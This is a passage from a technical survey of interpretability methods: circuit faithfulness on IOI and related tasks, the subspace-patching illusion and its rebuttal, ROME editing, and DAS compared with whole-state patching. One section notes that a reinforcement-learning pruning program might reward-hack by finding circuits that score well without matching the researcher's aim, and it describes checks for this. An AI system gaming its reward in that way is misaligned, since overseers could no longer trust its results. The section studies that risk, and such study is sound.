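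The model may also make its mistakes by such narrow margins that any small disturbance would flip them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing wrong answers with right answers that had equally narrow margins. The narrow margins explained some of the gaps on the science questions. For Llama-3.1 on the hard set, a circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 54.9% of the errors and only 46.7% of the equally close right answers. But on IOI, the gap remained for every circuit in the table.

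Not every circuit shows this gap. An EAP-IG circuit for the docstring task reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers. The manual docstring circuit also has a small gap under resampling, but mainly because it reproduces fewer than half of the model's right answers.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads that would let the manual IOI circuit reproduce the model's errors, and made 63 additions, each a head at a particular token position. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% where the model erred, and fell only from 99.3% to 98.9% on the rest. Random additions of the same structure raised agreement on errors to 41.3% at most. Shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name, by enough to lose as many right answers as the additions did, raised it to 20.4%. These controls are fairly convincing evidence that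 GPT-2 small makes many of its mistakes with the help of heads that the published circuit lacks.

Some of the missing information is about the object in the sentence. The added heads bring it in, which affects the S-inhibition heads and leads the name movers to copy the wrong name. Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with what the model would have computed for the word "snack", without changing the prompt. The circuit then went back to the right name in 107 of the 137 cases where the added heads had made it reproduce the model's error.

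They call reproducing the model's errors a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation. Whether it is necessary depends on what the explanation claims. A circuit meant to explain how the model gets IOI right could be correct and still miss errors that other components cause, but nobody could use it to find out why the model failed on a given prompt.

### Prompts chosen to make a circuit fail

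The role of the object fits what uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected in 2024, when they found that many of the IOI circuit's worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, for a million pairs in total, and this design can detect two different kinds of failure.

Seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt, a Python function with a parameter called `file`. The circuit predicted `file` as the next parameter, even though that word wasn't in the prompt it was completing. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso concluded that components outside the circuit play a strong part in this task. The failure also looks like a case of context distortion, because the replacement signals introduced an answer from their own prompt. When a circuit fails on many prompts with the same replacement, the replacement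 is at least part of the problem, whereas a circuit that fails on one prompt with every replacement probably lacks something that the prompt requires.

Some bad cases have a harmless explanation. The Greater-Than circuit did worst when the starting year ended in a number like 94 and the replacement year ended in 01. Few two-digit numbers are above 94, but nearly all are above 01, so the circuit gives some probability to years that the model would rule out.

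These searches cover only prompts that the templates can produce. The IOI prompts used just eight objects, so the circuit may do even worse on prompts with other objects. *CircuitKIT* paraphrases the prompts or inserts an irrelevant sentence, then checks whether the circuit's score stays the same. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest also using adversarial prompts in the search for circuits, but researchers would then need new ones for the final test.

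A good account of a circuit should also let researchers predict which prompts make the whole model fail. The OpenAI team did this with a model that has to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. In their account, the model computes the depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. That average shrinks as the list gets longer, so the model should start to treat long nested lists as flat ones. The complete, unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. So the pruning method that can find a circuit for a nonsense task also led to a correct prediction about a real model. That prediction is much better evidence for the account than the circuit's score.

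### Checks for circuits found by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning optimizes a score explicitly. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program by trial and error to remove edges from GPT-2 small. The program received more reward for smaller circuits and a heavy penalty if faithfulness fell below a target. Such a program might find circuits that earn the reward but aren't what the researcher wanted, which is called reward hacking. Khadka therefore proposed three further checks and applied them to seven tasks the program had not trained on.

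| Check | Result | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Does the circuit contain the parts that earlier researchers identified? | All of them in four tasks, 11 of 12 and 7 of 8 in two others | A circuit that gets the right output by a different route |
| Does removing the circuit destroy the behaviour? | Faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04 | A circuit that can do the task but that the model doesn't need |
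| Does a random circuit of the same size do as well? | Its faithfulness was 0.00 | A circuit that scores well only because it is large or the test is easy |

The first check is the only one that uses evidence from outside the scoring procedure. It would flag the circuit from *CircuitKIT* that had perfect faithfulness on IOI but shared no heads with the published one. However, it needs a published circuit, so it couldn't be used on the seventh task, naming a country's capital, which had none. Large circuits can also pass it easily. Khadka's had between 480 and 1,175 edges, and a random circuit of that size may well include many of the known heads. A fair baseline would count how many known heads appear in random circuits of the same size.

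Removing the circuit would show if it contained only one half of a redundant pair, as in the OR example, but would not reveal surplus parts or general-purpose components. The tests by Shi and colleagues showed that the comparison with random circuits is the easiest to pass.

These checks can reject a circuit that is badly wrong, but they are too coarse for the choice that Geng and colleagues studied. Two circuits that differ in a few edges would probably both contain the known parts, be necessary and beat random circuits. The first check also tests only which parts are present, so it would pass the pronoun circuit from the sparse model, which kept the right attention head but lost the attention pattern that the head uses in the intact model.

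## How patching a subspace can work by a route the model does not use

Researchers can know that an attention head belongs to a circuit without knowing what information the head passes on. To find out, they often look for the part of a component's output that carries one particular piece of information. They test their choice by copying only that part from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes as expected. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the expected change doesn't prove that the model keeps the information there and uses it, because the patch itself can open a route to the output that the intact model doesn't use.

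### Patching one direction instead of a whole state

Whole-state patching copies everything in a state. At the end of an IOI sentence, the residual stream contains information about which name came first, along with much else, so copying all of it can't show which part mattered. Copying single neurons is more precise, but information often lies along a direction, which is a weighted mix of many neurons.

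*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes the AND of two inputs. It has two hidden neurons, each responding to a mixture of both inputs, and outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Suppose we want to change only the first input from 0 to 1. If we copy the first neuron's value from the second run into the first, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still outputs "false". If we instead copy the component along (0.94, 0.34), the direction that encodes the first input, the state becomes (0.60, 1.28) and the output is "true". The network encodes its two inputs along separate directions, each spread across both neurons.

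To write this as a formula, let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let $v \cdot h$ be the amount of a state $h$ that lies along it. Patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

The amount along $v$ now comes from A, and everything at right angles to $v$ still comes from B. Subspace patching with several directions works the same way.

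The remaining problem is how to find $v$. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it by gradient descent. The researcher chooses a place in the model and collects pairs of prompts for which the patch should produce a known answer. DAS patches along a trial direction, measures how far the output is from that answer, and adjusts the direction to bring it closer. The model's own weights stay fixed. The original version learns a whole rotation of the state, so it can look for several variables at once. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses the simpler one-dimensional version, which minimizes

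$$-\sum_{(A,B)} \log p\left(y_A \mid B,\ \text{patched from } A \text{ along } v\right)$$

where $y_A$ is the right answer for prompt A.

DAS can find structure that a search over neurons misses. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects are either both made up of equal objects or both made up of unequal ones. They tested whether the network first works out if the objects in each pair are equal. Pat
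ches along the directions that DAS found had the effect this account predicts 100% of the time, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons in a brute-force search.

However, the objective depends only on the output after the patch, so DAS can select any direction that produces the desired answer, whether or not the model normally uses it. Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on untrained networks that did no better than chance at the task. It failed in small networks, which they found reassuring, but began to succeed when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

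### How two useless directions make a useful one

Makelov and colleagues mostly studied directions inside MLPs. An MLP expands the residual-stream vector into a longer list of neuron activations, then multiplies that list by a matrix, $W_{out}$, to get the vector it adds back to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the list has 3,072 entries and the output vector has 768. So at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space, three quarters of the total, have no effect on the MLP's output.

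A patch along $v$ needs two things to work. The two prompts must differ along $v$, or the patch adds nothing. Changing the state along $v$ must also be able to change the output. One would expect a direction with both properties to be one that the model uses, but it can also get them from two unrelated directions:

- A disconnected direction, $v_{\text{dis}}$, differs between the prompts but can't affect the output, because $W_{out}v_{\text{dis}} = 0$.
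- A dormant direction, $v_{\text{dor}}$, could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts.

Suppose these two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and let

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{dis}} + v_{\text{dor}}\right)$$

Let $\delta = v_{\text{dis}} \cdot h_A - v_{\text{dis}} \cdot h_B$ be the difference between the prompts along the disconnected direction. There is no difference along the dormant direction, so the difference along $v$ is $\delta/\sqrt{2}$. The patch adds this amount of $v$ to the state:

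$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \frac{\delta}{2}\,v_{\text{dis}} + \frac{\delta}{2}\,v_{\text{dor}}$$

When the MLP multiplies the patched state by $W_{out}$, the first term disappears and the second doesn't. The MLP's output changes by

$$\frac{\delta}{2}\,W_{out}\,v_{\text{dor}}$$

The size of the change comes from the disconnected direction, and its effect on the output comes from the dormant one. Patching along either direction alone would not change the output. An equal mixture gives the largest effect, because patching along a mixture at angle $\alpha$ changes the dormant part by $\delta\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees. Optimizing for large effects therefore favors this kind of mixture.

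### A toy network

Makelov and colleagues give an example with three hidden units. The network multiplies its input $x$ by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get its hidden state, then combines the hidden units with the weights (0, 2, 1):

$$x \;\mapsto\; h = (x, 0, x) \;\mapsto\; y = 0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x$$

The output always equals the input. The third unit carries the signal, because the first is disconnected (its outgoing weight is 0) and the second is dormant (its activation is always 0).

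We now patch from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so the amounts along $v$ are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$. The patch adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,v = (2, 2, 0)$ to the second state, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The other possible patches compare as follows.

| What the patch copies | Hidden state | Output |
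|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit (disconnected) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the direction has the same effect on the output as patching the third unit. But after the direction is patched, the third unit still has the value 1, and the extra 4 reaches the output through the second unit, which is always 0 in the unpatched network. No input could produce the state (3, 2, 1), because the first and third units are always equal without patching.

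Makelov and colleagues point out a weakness in their own example. If we describe the same hidden layer with a suitably rotated set of axes, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ becomes an axis that carries the input to the output, and the other two axes become a disconnected direction and a dormant one. In the toy network, nothing makes one set of axes more correct than the other. They argue that real models are different, because an equivalent rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, and a transformer's components do seem to have different functions. So their claim that a direction is illusory depends partly on treating components as meaningful units.

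### The position signal in the IOI circuit

Their test in a real model used the position signal in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, which the S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, send to the name movers. This signal has only two values (avoid the first name or avoid the second), so one direction could be enough to carry it.

They trained DAS at the last token of the sentence in two places between these groups of heads: the neuron activations of the MLP in layer 8, and the residual stream after layer 8. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP. The paired sentences in the test differed only in which of the two names came first, so a successful patch should make the model favour the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The test used different names, objects, places and sentence templates from training, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

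Makelov and colleagues then split each learned direction into a connected part and a disconnected part, and patched along each separately. In the table, the first number is the average fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value. At 100% the two names have equal logits, above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit, and a negative number means the model became more confident in the right name. The number in brackets is how often the model predicted the wrong name.

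| What the patch copies | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Its connected part alone | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
| The whole state | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The MLP results fit the derivation well. Copying the learned direction removes almost half of the logit difference, but copying everything in the MLP, including that direction, slightly helps the model. Removing the disconnected part from the direction eliminates most of the effect, even though $W_{out}$ maps that part to zero. The connected part has some effect alone, so it is only approximately dormant. The connected part is about 0.75 times as long as the full direction and the disconnected part about 0.65 times, close to the equal mixture the theory predicts. If the effect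 is proportional to the change in the MLP's output, these figures imply that about 39 of the 46.7 points come from variation along the disconnected part.

The activations support the same conclusion. They differed much more between the two name orders along the disconnected part than along the connected one. Before the patch, the MLP's output differed only weakly between the two orders in the direction that affects the name movers' attention. After the patch, it differed strongly, with the sign reversed.

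The patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, but Makelov and colleagues argue that no single component should be able to reverse the answer, because four heads write the position signal and three heads are its main readers. By that standard, an effect of 46.7% from one direction in one component is large.

It is also possible that the MLP represents name order in more than one dimension, and that a single direction gives a distorted picture of it. The researchers therefore trained DAS to find 100 directions at once. In the MLP, patching along all 100 lowered the logit difference by 62%. They then split each direction into its connected and disconnected parts and patched along the resulting 200 directions, which lowered the logit difference by only 17%. This larger patch copies the two parts independently, so a difference along one can no longer cause a change along the other.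 In the residual stream, the same procedure hardly changed the effect, which went from 190% to 200%.

### An MLP with random weights

In the most direct control, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the activations of an MLP with random weights, scaled so that the size of its output matched the original's. They left the real MLP in the model, because a model with a random layer might produce nonsense, and added to its output the change that the patch made to the random MLP's output. The resulting direction lowered the logit difference even more than the direction from the trained MLP had.

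A random MLP can't have learned anything about names, so the control shows that DAS can find an effective direction at this location whatever the MLP has learned. Finding one is therefore not evidence that the MLP takes part in the task. The control doesn't prove that the direction in the trained MLP is illusory, but splitting that direction into two parts and patching the whole MLP provide separate evidence that it is.

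How well DAS works depends on the layer. When Makelov and colleagues trained it separately at every layer, it worked best in layer 8 and well in the neighbouring layers, where the position signal is present and some name movers have not yet read it. It had much less effect in other layers, even when they trained it on only two names to encourage overfitting.

### Why the residual-stream direction is more credible

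DAS also found the residual-stream direction by optimizing the output, so its large effect alone doesn't make it more trustworthy. The direction had a larger effect than the whole state it belongs to (140.7% compared with 123.6%). This pattern is common, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) attributes it largely to training objectives that reward bigger effects. Further evidence about how the model produces and uses the signal made the direction credible.

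Removing the disconnected part made little difference here. Makelov and colleagues had to define "disconnected" differently, because every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 can affect some later component. They counted a direction as connected if it can directly affect where the three name movers attend. These directions make up a quarter of the space. A random direction would have, on average, half its length in that quarter, and the learned direction had 91% of its length there. The definition ignores other later heads, such as the backup name movers, and this may explain why the "disconnected" part still had an effect of 13.9%.

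They also found a similar direction without using DAS. They calculated which small change to the residual stream would most strongly shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. This calculation does not use the model's final answer. The calculated direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.78 with the learned direction, whereas two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.03. Patching along the calculated direction lowered the logit difference by 111.5%.

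Next, they checked which components write to the learned direction in the intact model. Of all the heads and MLPs, only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts for the two name orders. The MLP in layer 8 did not, although patching its illusory direction made it write to the learned direction. The learned direction thus connects the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as sending the signal with those they had identified as receiving it.

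Another advantage of patching the residual stream is that everything earlier components contribute at the last token passes through it, so none of their signal can bypass the patched state. The S-inhibition heads' signal can bypass the layer 8 MLP, however, because it also travels directly along the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend looking for subspaces in bottlenecks like the residual stream, and checking them by more than their effect on the final output.

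### Editing a fact in a layer that does not store it

The same thing happens with factual recall. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, completes correctly. For each pair, they used DAS to find a direction in an MLP that would replace one answer with the other, for example so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" would continue with "Rome". Patching along these directions very often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they patched only the connected part, and copying the whole MLP state had a negligible effect on the logit difference.

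This result helps explain a puzzle about fact editing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, which changes a fact by slightly altering one MLP's $W_{out}$. The paper first used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers that matter for recalling facts. It then applied ROME at various layers. Editing worked best at the layers that tracing had identified, and the paper took this as confirmation that those MLPs store the facts.

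In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing results with edit success for 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. If edits work by overwriting a stored fact, tracing should have helped more, because edits should work best in the layers where it finds that fact. In every layer they tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. They suggested that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to, but left open how an edit could work in the others.

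Makelov and colleagues explain this by comparing the mathematics of an edit with that of a patch. ROME makes a rank-one edit, which replaces $W_{out}$ with $W_{out} + ab^\top$ for two vectors $a$ and $b$. The changes to the MLP's output are

$$\text{edit: } (b \cdot h)\,a \qquad\qquad \text{patch: } (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,W_{out}\,v$$

The patch and the edit both add a fixed direction to the output, multiplied by a number that depends on the MLP's activations. Any patch can therefore be turned into an edit by setting $a$ to the change the patch makes to the output and choosing $b$ so that $b \cdot h_B = 1$. At the patched token, the edit then has the same effect as the patch. An edit is permanent and also acts on every other token, but in tests this made a negligible difference to the model's predictions.

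An edit can be turned into a patch only approximately. A patch along a direction of length 1 can't make a large enough change, so the researchers allowed $v$ to have any length and set the amount along it to zero instead of copying it from another prompt. The resulting patch closely imitated ROME in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the disconnected part of $v$, the patch achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

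So an edit can work without finding and overwriting a stored fact. An MLP's activations differ between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum simply because the subject's name has already reached the residual stream. Some of that difference lies along directions that $W_{out}$ ignores. The edit makes the MLP respond to those directions with an output that leads to the new answer. This is fine for someone who only wants to change the fact, but the edit's success doesn't show that the layer had stored it. Makelov and colleagues measured only the new answer's probability and the overall disturbance to the MLP's output, and did not check whether related facts changed as they should.

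More recent work on attention heads supports the conclusion about storage, though it doesn't test this mechanism. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make Alpaca-7B more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 heads. They first chose the heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. With a simple editing method, these heads worked far better than random ones, which seemed to show that they were special. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five of the edits matched the result of training the whole model for truthfulness.

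### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the illusion in only two settings, both with GPT-2 models, but they expect it in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. If an early component writes a feature along some direction of the residual stream and a later component reads it there, an MLP between them should contain both directions the illusion requires, even if that MLP plays no part in the task.

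The dormant direction exists because $W_{out}$ can produce any output. It maps 3,072 dimensions onto 768, and Makelov and colleagues checked that its outputs span all 768. Some pattern of neuron activations would therefore make the MLP write along whatever direction the later component reads.

The disconnected direction exists because the MLP's input, the residual stream, already contains the feature. The neurons' activations will therefore usually differ according to the feature, and because three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected, part of that difference should lie in them. The MLP's nonlinear step could in principle destroy the difference, so Makelov and colleagues compared the geometry of activations before and after that step, within the disconnected dimensions only. The geometry before the step predicted the geometry after it well in every layer of GPT-2 small except layer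 0, with an $R^2$ of around 0.8 or higher. They also shifted the residual stream forwards or backwards along random directions and trained a classifier to tell from the neurons which way they had shifted it. The classifier was right 87% of the time when the shift was 1% of the residual stream's length, and 99.6% of the time when it was 10%.

The argument doesn't depend on what the MLP has learned, which is consistent with the result with random weights. It does require the feature to lie along a single direction and stay there across layers. It also doesn't establish how large the effect of the patch will be, so some of these directions may be too weak to mislead anyone.

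The same results allow another interpretation, which Makelov and colleagues take seriously. Instead of one disconnected and one dormant direction, we could describe the MLP with their sum and their difference. Both vary with the feature and affect the output, but their effects are equal and opposite, like those of the two constants in the toy model of Niels and Iván. In this description, the MLP does carry the signal twice, and the patch reveals one copy by changing it without the other. We can't choose between the two descriptions on mathematical grounds alone. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation less likely because, by the argument above, it would have to be almost perfect in nearly every MLP between communicating components, including one with random weights. Patrawala and colleagues found partial opposition between neighbouring layers, which makes cancellation in general less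 surprising, but that opposition is far from perfect. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the definition of an illusion and the experiments.

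## Disputes over the subspace illusion and checks on a learned subspace

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, accept the algebra behind the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. They also expect MLPs between two communicating components to often contain directions that produce it, but they object to calling it an illusion. In their view, patching along these directions reveals real facts about how a network represents information, and interpretability methods should be able to find those facts.

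### Why a correct direction can have a disconnected part

Makelov and colleagues mainly test whether the connected part of a learned direction keeps most of the effect. Wu and colleagues answer that a good direction can fail this test. Earlier layers determine the directions along which a hidden state varies across inputs, while the next weight matrix determines which directions have no effect. Nothing forces these two sets of directions to be at right angles, so a real representation will usually vary partly along directions with no effect, and a direction that follows this variation will have a disconnected part. The axis of a single neuron usually has one too, so ordinary patching of single neurons could also fail the test.

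They also read the toy network differently. Its hidden state is $h = (x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which we can rewrite as

$$2h_2 + h_3 = (h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2) + h_3 = x - x + x$$

The network then copies its input in two ways, and the middle term cancels one of the copies. Patching the supposedly illusory direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ replaces the first $x$, and patching the third unit replaces the last one, so either patch makes the network output the new input. Makelov and colleagues concede that this is a fair reading of the toy network, but they doubt that it carries over to MLPs in real models.

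### Applying the test to an accepted direction

Wu and colleagues then applied the test to the third unit, $(0,0,1)$, which Makelov and colleagues had presented as the direction that really carries the signal. The output weights are $w = (0,2,1)$, and the connected part of a direction is its projection onto $w$:

$$(0,0,1) = \underbrace{(0,-0.4,\,0.8)}_{\text{disconnected}} + \underbrace{(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)}_{\text{connected}}$$

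Suppose we patch from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$, so that the two hidden states differ by $(4,0,4)$. The difference along the connected part is $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$. The patch therefore adds $0.8 \times (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16)$ to the state, which raises the output from 1 to 1.8. Patching the full direction raises it to 5. The connected part keeps only 20% of the effect, so the accepted direction looks illusory.

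However, the connected part has a length of only about 0.45, and the patching formula assumes a direction of length 1. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as patching along the subspace that the connected part spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. This gives $(0,2,1)/\sqrt{5}$. The difference along it is $4/\sqrt{5}$, so the patch adds

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt5}\cdot\frac{(0,2,1)}{\sqrt5} = (0,\,1.6,\,0.8)$$

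and the output is $1 + 2 \times 1.6 + 0.8 = 5$. The connected part now has the full effect.

Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales both parts, but they expect this to make the illusory effect larger. For this direction, rescaling instead reduces the gap between the two patches from 3.2 to 0. They probably put the rescaled parts into their formula for the gap, which would then give 8. But that formula holds only if the two parts add up to the original direction, and after rescaling they no longer do.

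The test still doesn't work in the toy network, as one can see by applying it to the illusory direction too.

| Direction | Full patch | Connected part, original length | Connected part, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0,1)$, accepted | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, illusory | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

In a network with a single linear output, the connected part of every direction lies along $w$. After rescaling, all directions with a connected part become the same direction and pass. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the accepted one keeps only 20%, although the accepted one should keep more.

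An MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs, so the connected part can point in many directions and the rescaled test can fail. It did fail for the MLP direction in the IOI experiment, where the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The figure of 1.8 is therefore no evidence that the test misjudged that direction. But the unrescaled calculation supports the narrower point that a large disconnected share isn't enough to make a direction illusory. The disconnected part accounts for 80% of the difference along the accepted direction in the toy network, compared with about 84% for the MLP direction.

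### Flipped answers and logits

Wu and colleagues also doubt that DAS found anything in the MLP. They judge a direction by how often patching it produces the intended answer, which they call interchange intervention accuracy. The MLP direction scored 4.2%, although the model solves about 92% of the prompts. In earlier work on the language model Alpaca, some of the same researchers had found directions that scored around 85%. By this standard, DAS had correctly failed to find a position signal in the MLP, and there was no illusion.

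They also show how the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the wrong name 0.495, and a patch changes these to 0.5025 and 0.4975. The logit difference has fallen by half, but the answer is the same and almost as likely as before.

GPT-2 small favors the right name much more strongly than that on IOI. Makelov and colleagues point out that an average logit difference of 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. Lowering the logit difference by 46.7% leaves odds of about 6 to 1. They add that three components with the same effect would together reverse the answer.

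The reply contains further evidence for their view. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment in more places, accuracy was 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, 48% in that layer's combined attention output and 4% in its MLP. Each attention head in the layer scored 0% on its own, including the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10, which scored below 20% together. Wu and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across many heads. A cutoff that rules out the MLP direction at 4% would also rule out each head that contributes to the signal. Accuracy is thus a reasonable measure for a bottleneck like the residual stream but too coarse for a single component, where the change in logits is more informative.

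Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. If a direction turns "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair of prompts, that shows only that the patch returns the other prompt's answer, which is true of any patch that works. Wu and colleagues would train on many facts and test on new ones. Their criticism doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which tested on new prompts.

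### Comparing a part with the whole state

In the toy network, copying the whole state has the same effect as patching either direction, but in the MLP it doesn't reproduce any of the effect of patching the learned direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz built a general theory around this comparison. They use whole-state patching as the reference for every learned direction because it involves no training and transfers everything the network computed at that location.

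Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two states, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, i.e. the direction in which a small change to the state raises the logit difference fastest. If the output is roughly linear in the state, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

For a full set of directions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ at right angles to each other, these effects add up to the effect of the whole state:

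$$\sum_j (w \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta$$

Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole state only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example with $\Delta = (1,0)$ and gradient $w = (1,1)$. Copying the whole state and patching along $\Delta$ both have an effect of 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.21, and the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.21. The halfway direction has a larger effect because it also moves the state along the second coordinate, which the change of input leaves alone, and not because it isolates the variable more cleanly. If the gradient is instead $w = (0,1)$, copying the whole state has no effect and patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the subspace illusion, with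 $\Delta$ as the disconnected direction and $w$ as the dormant one.

The best direction is always the one halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. If the angle between them is $\theta$, it exceeds the whole state by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

In the toy network, $\cos\theta = 1/\sqrt{10}$ and the factor is about 2.1, so the direction with the largest effect raises the output from 1 to about 9.3, well above the correct output of 5 for the new input. Training on an objective that always rewards a larger output would select this direction over both directions in the dispute.

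### Results across fourteen models

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and fourteen models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They started with the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. DAS with its usual cross-entropy objective, which rewards a higher probability for the intended answer, exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations. In the median task, its effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times that of copying the whole state, depending on the model.

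They then kept the same random starting directions and changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead of rewarding ever higher probabilities. The effects of the learned directions ended up a median of 3% away from that target. This is strong evidence that the excess comes mainly from the objective. The excess also doesn't seem to come from a second feature working against the first. In one benchmark's agreement tasks, the paired sentences differ in the noun as well as in whether it is singular or plural, but the excess was about the same when Tanyel and Ayvaz used pairs that differed only in number.

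They compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another region. Most of these DAS effects were small; the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

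At a given place inside the network, the right target for DAS is the effect of patching the whole state there. When aimed at this value, DAS came close to it. When aimed at the effect of replacing the whole input, DAS overshot the whole-state effect at most places, because a single place usually carries only part of the whole-input effect.

Much of the excess inside the network depends on attention. A learned direction can make later heads attend more to the patched position, even where copying the whole state would not. Holding all later attention patterns at their unpatched values removed 58% of the excess, but whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

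The theory is an approximation. It is less accurate inside the network, where it only partly predicts how far the effect of DAS will exceed that of the whole state at a given place. The comparison doesn't depend on the theory because it uses two measured effects.

### The CausalGym ranking and a three-step check

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark, ranks direction-finding methods by how strongly their patches change the output on 29 grammatical tasks. DAS ranked first. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published scores by the benchmark's baseline scores for whole-state patching. The median ratio for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size, and DAS was the only method that consistently exceeded the baseline.

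They also found that the released code swaps the token positions of the two prompts, which matters for 19 of the tasks. After the correction, simple methods such as the difference between class averages rose to nearly the level of whole-state patching, and DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching. DAS's lead therefore shows that it finds directions with larger effects, but not that it locates the relevant information better. The route that CausalGym had traced for words like "any", which need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence, also appeared in the whole-state results, so that finding still stands.

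Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, alone or together with one other region of the sentence, whichever gives more. Include a confidence interval.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this value. Attribute any excess to the training objective, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
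3. If the whole state has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses that place.

They also advise repeating the patch with attention held fixed. All of this takes at most five patched runs per pair of prompts.

In the IOI results, the MLP direction fails at the third step. The residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, passes with a ratio of 1.14. The excess over 1 is neither a reason to reject the direction nor extra evidence for it.

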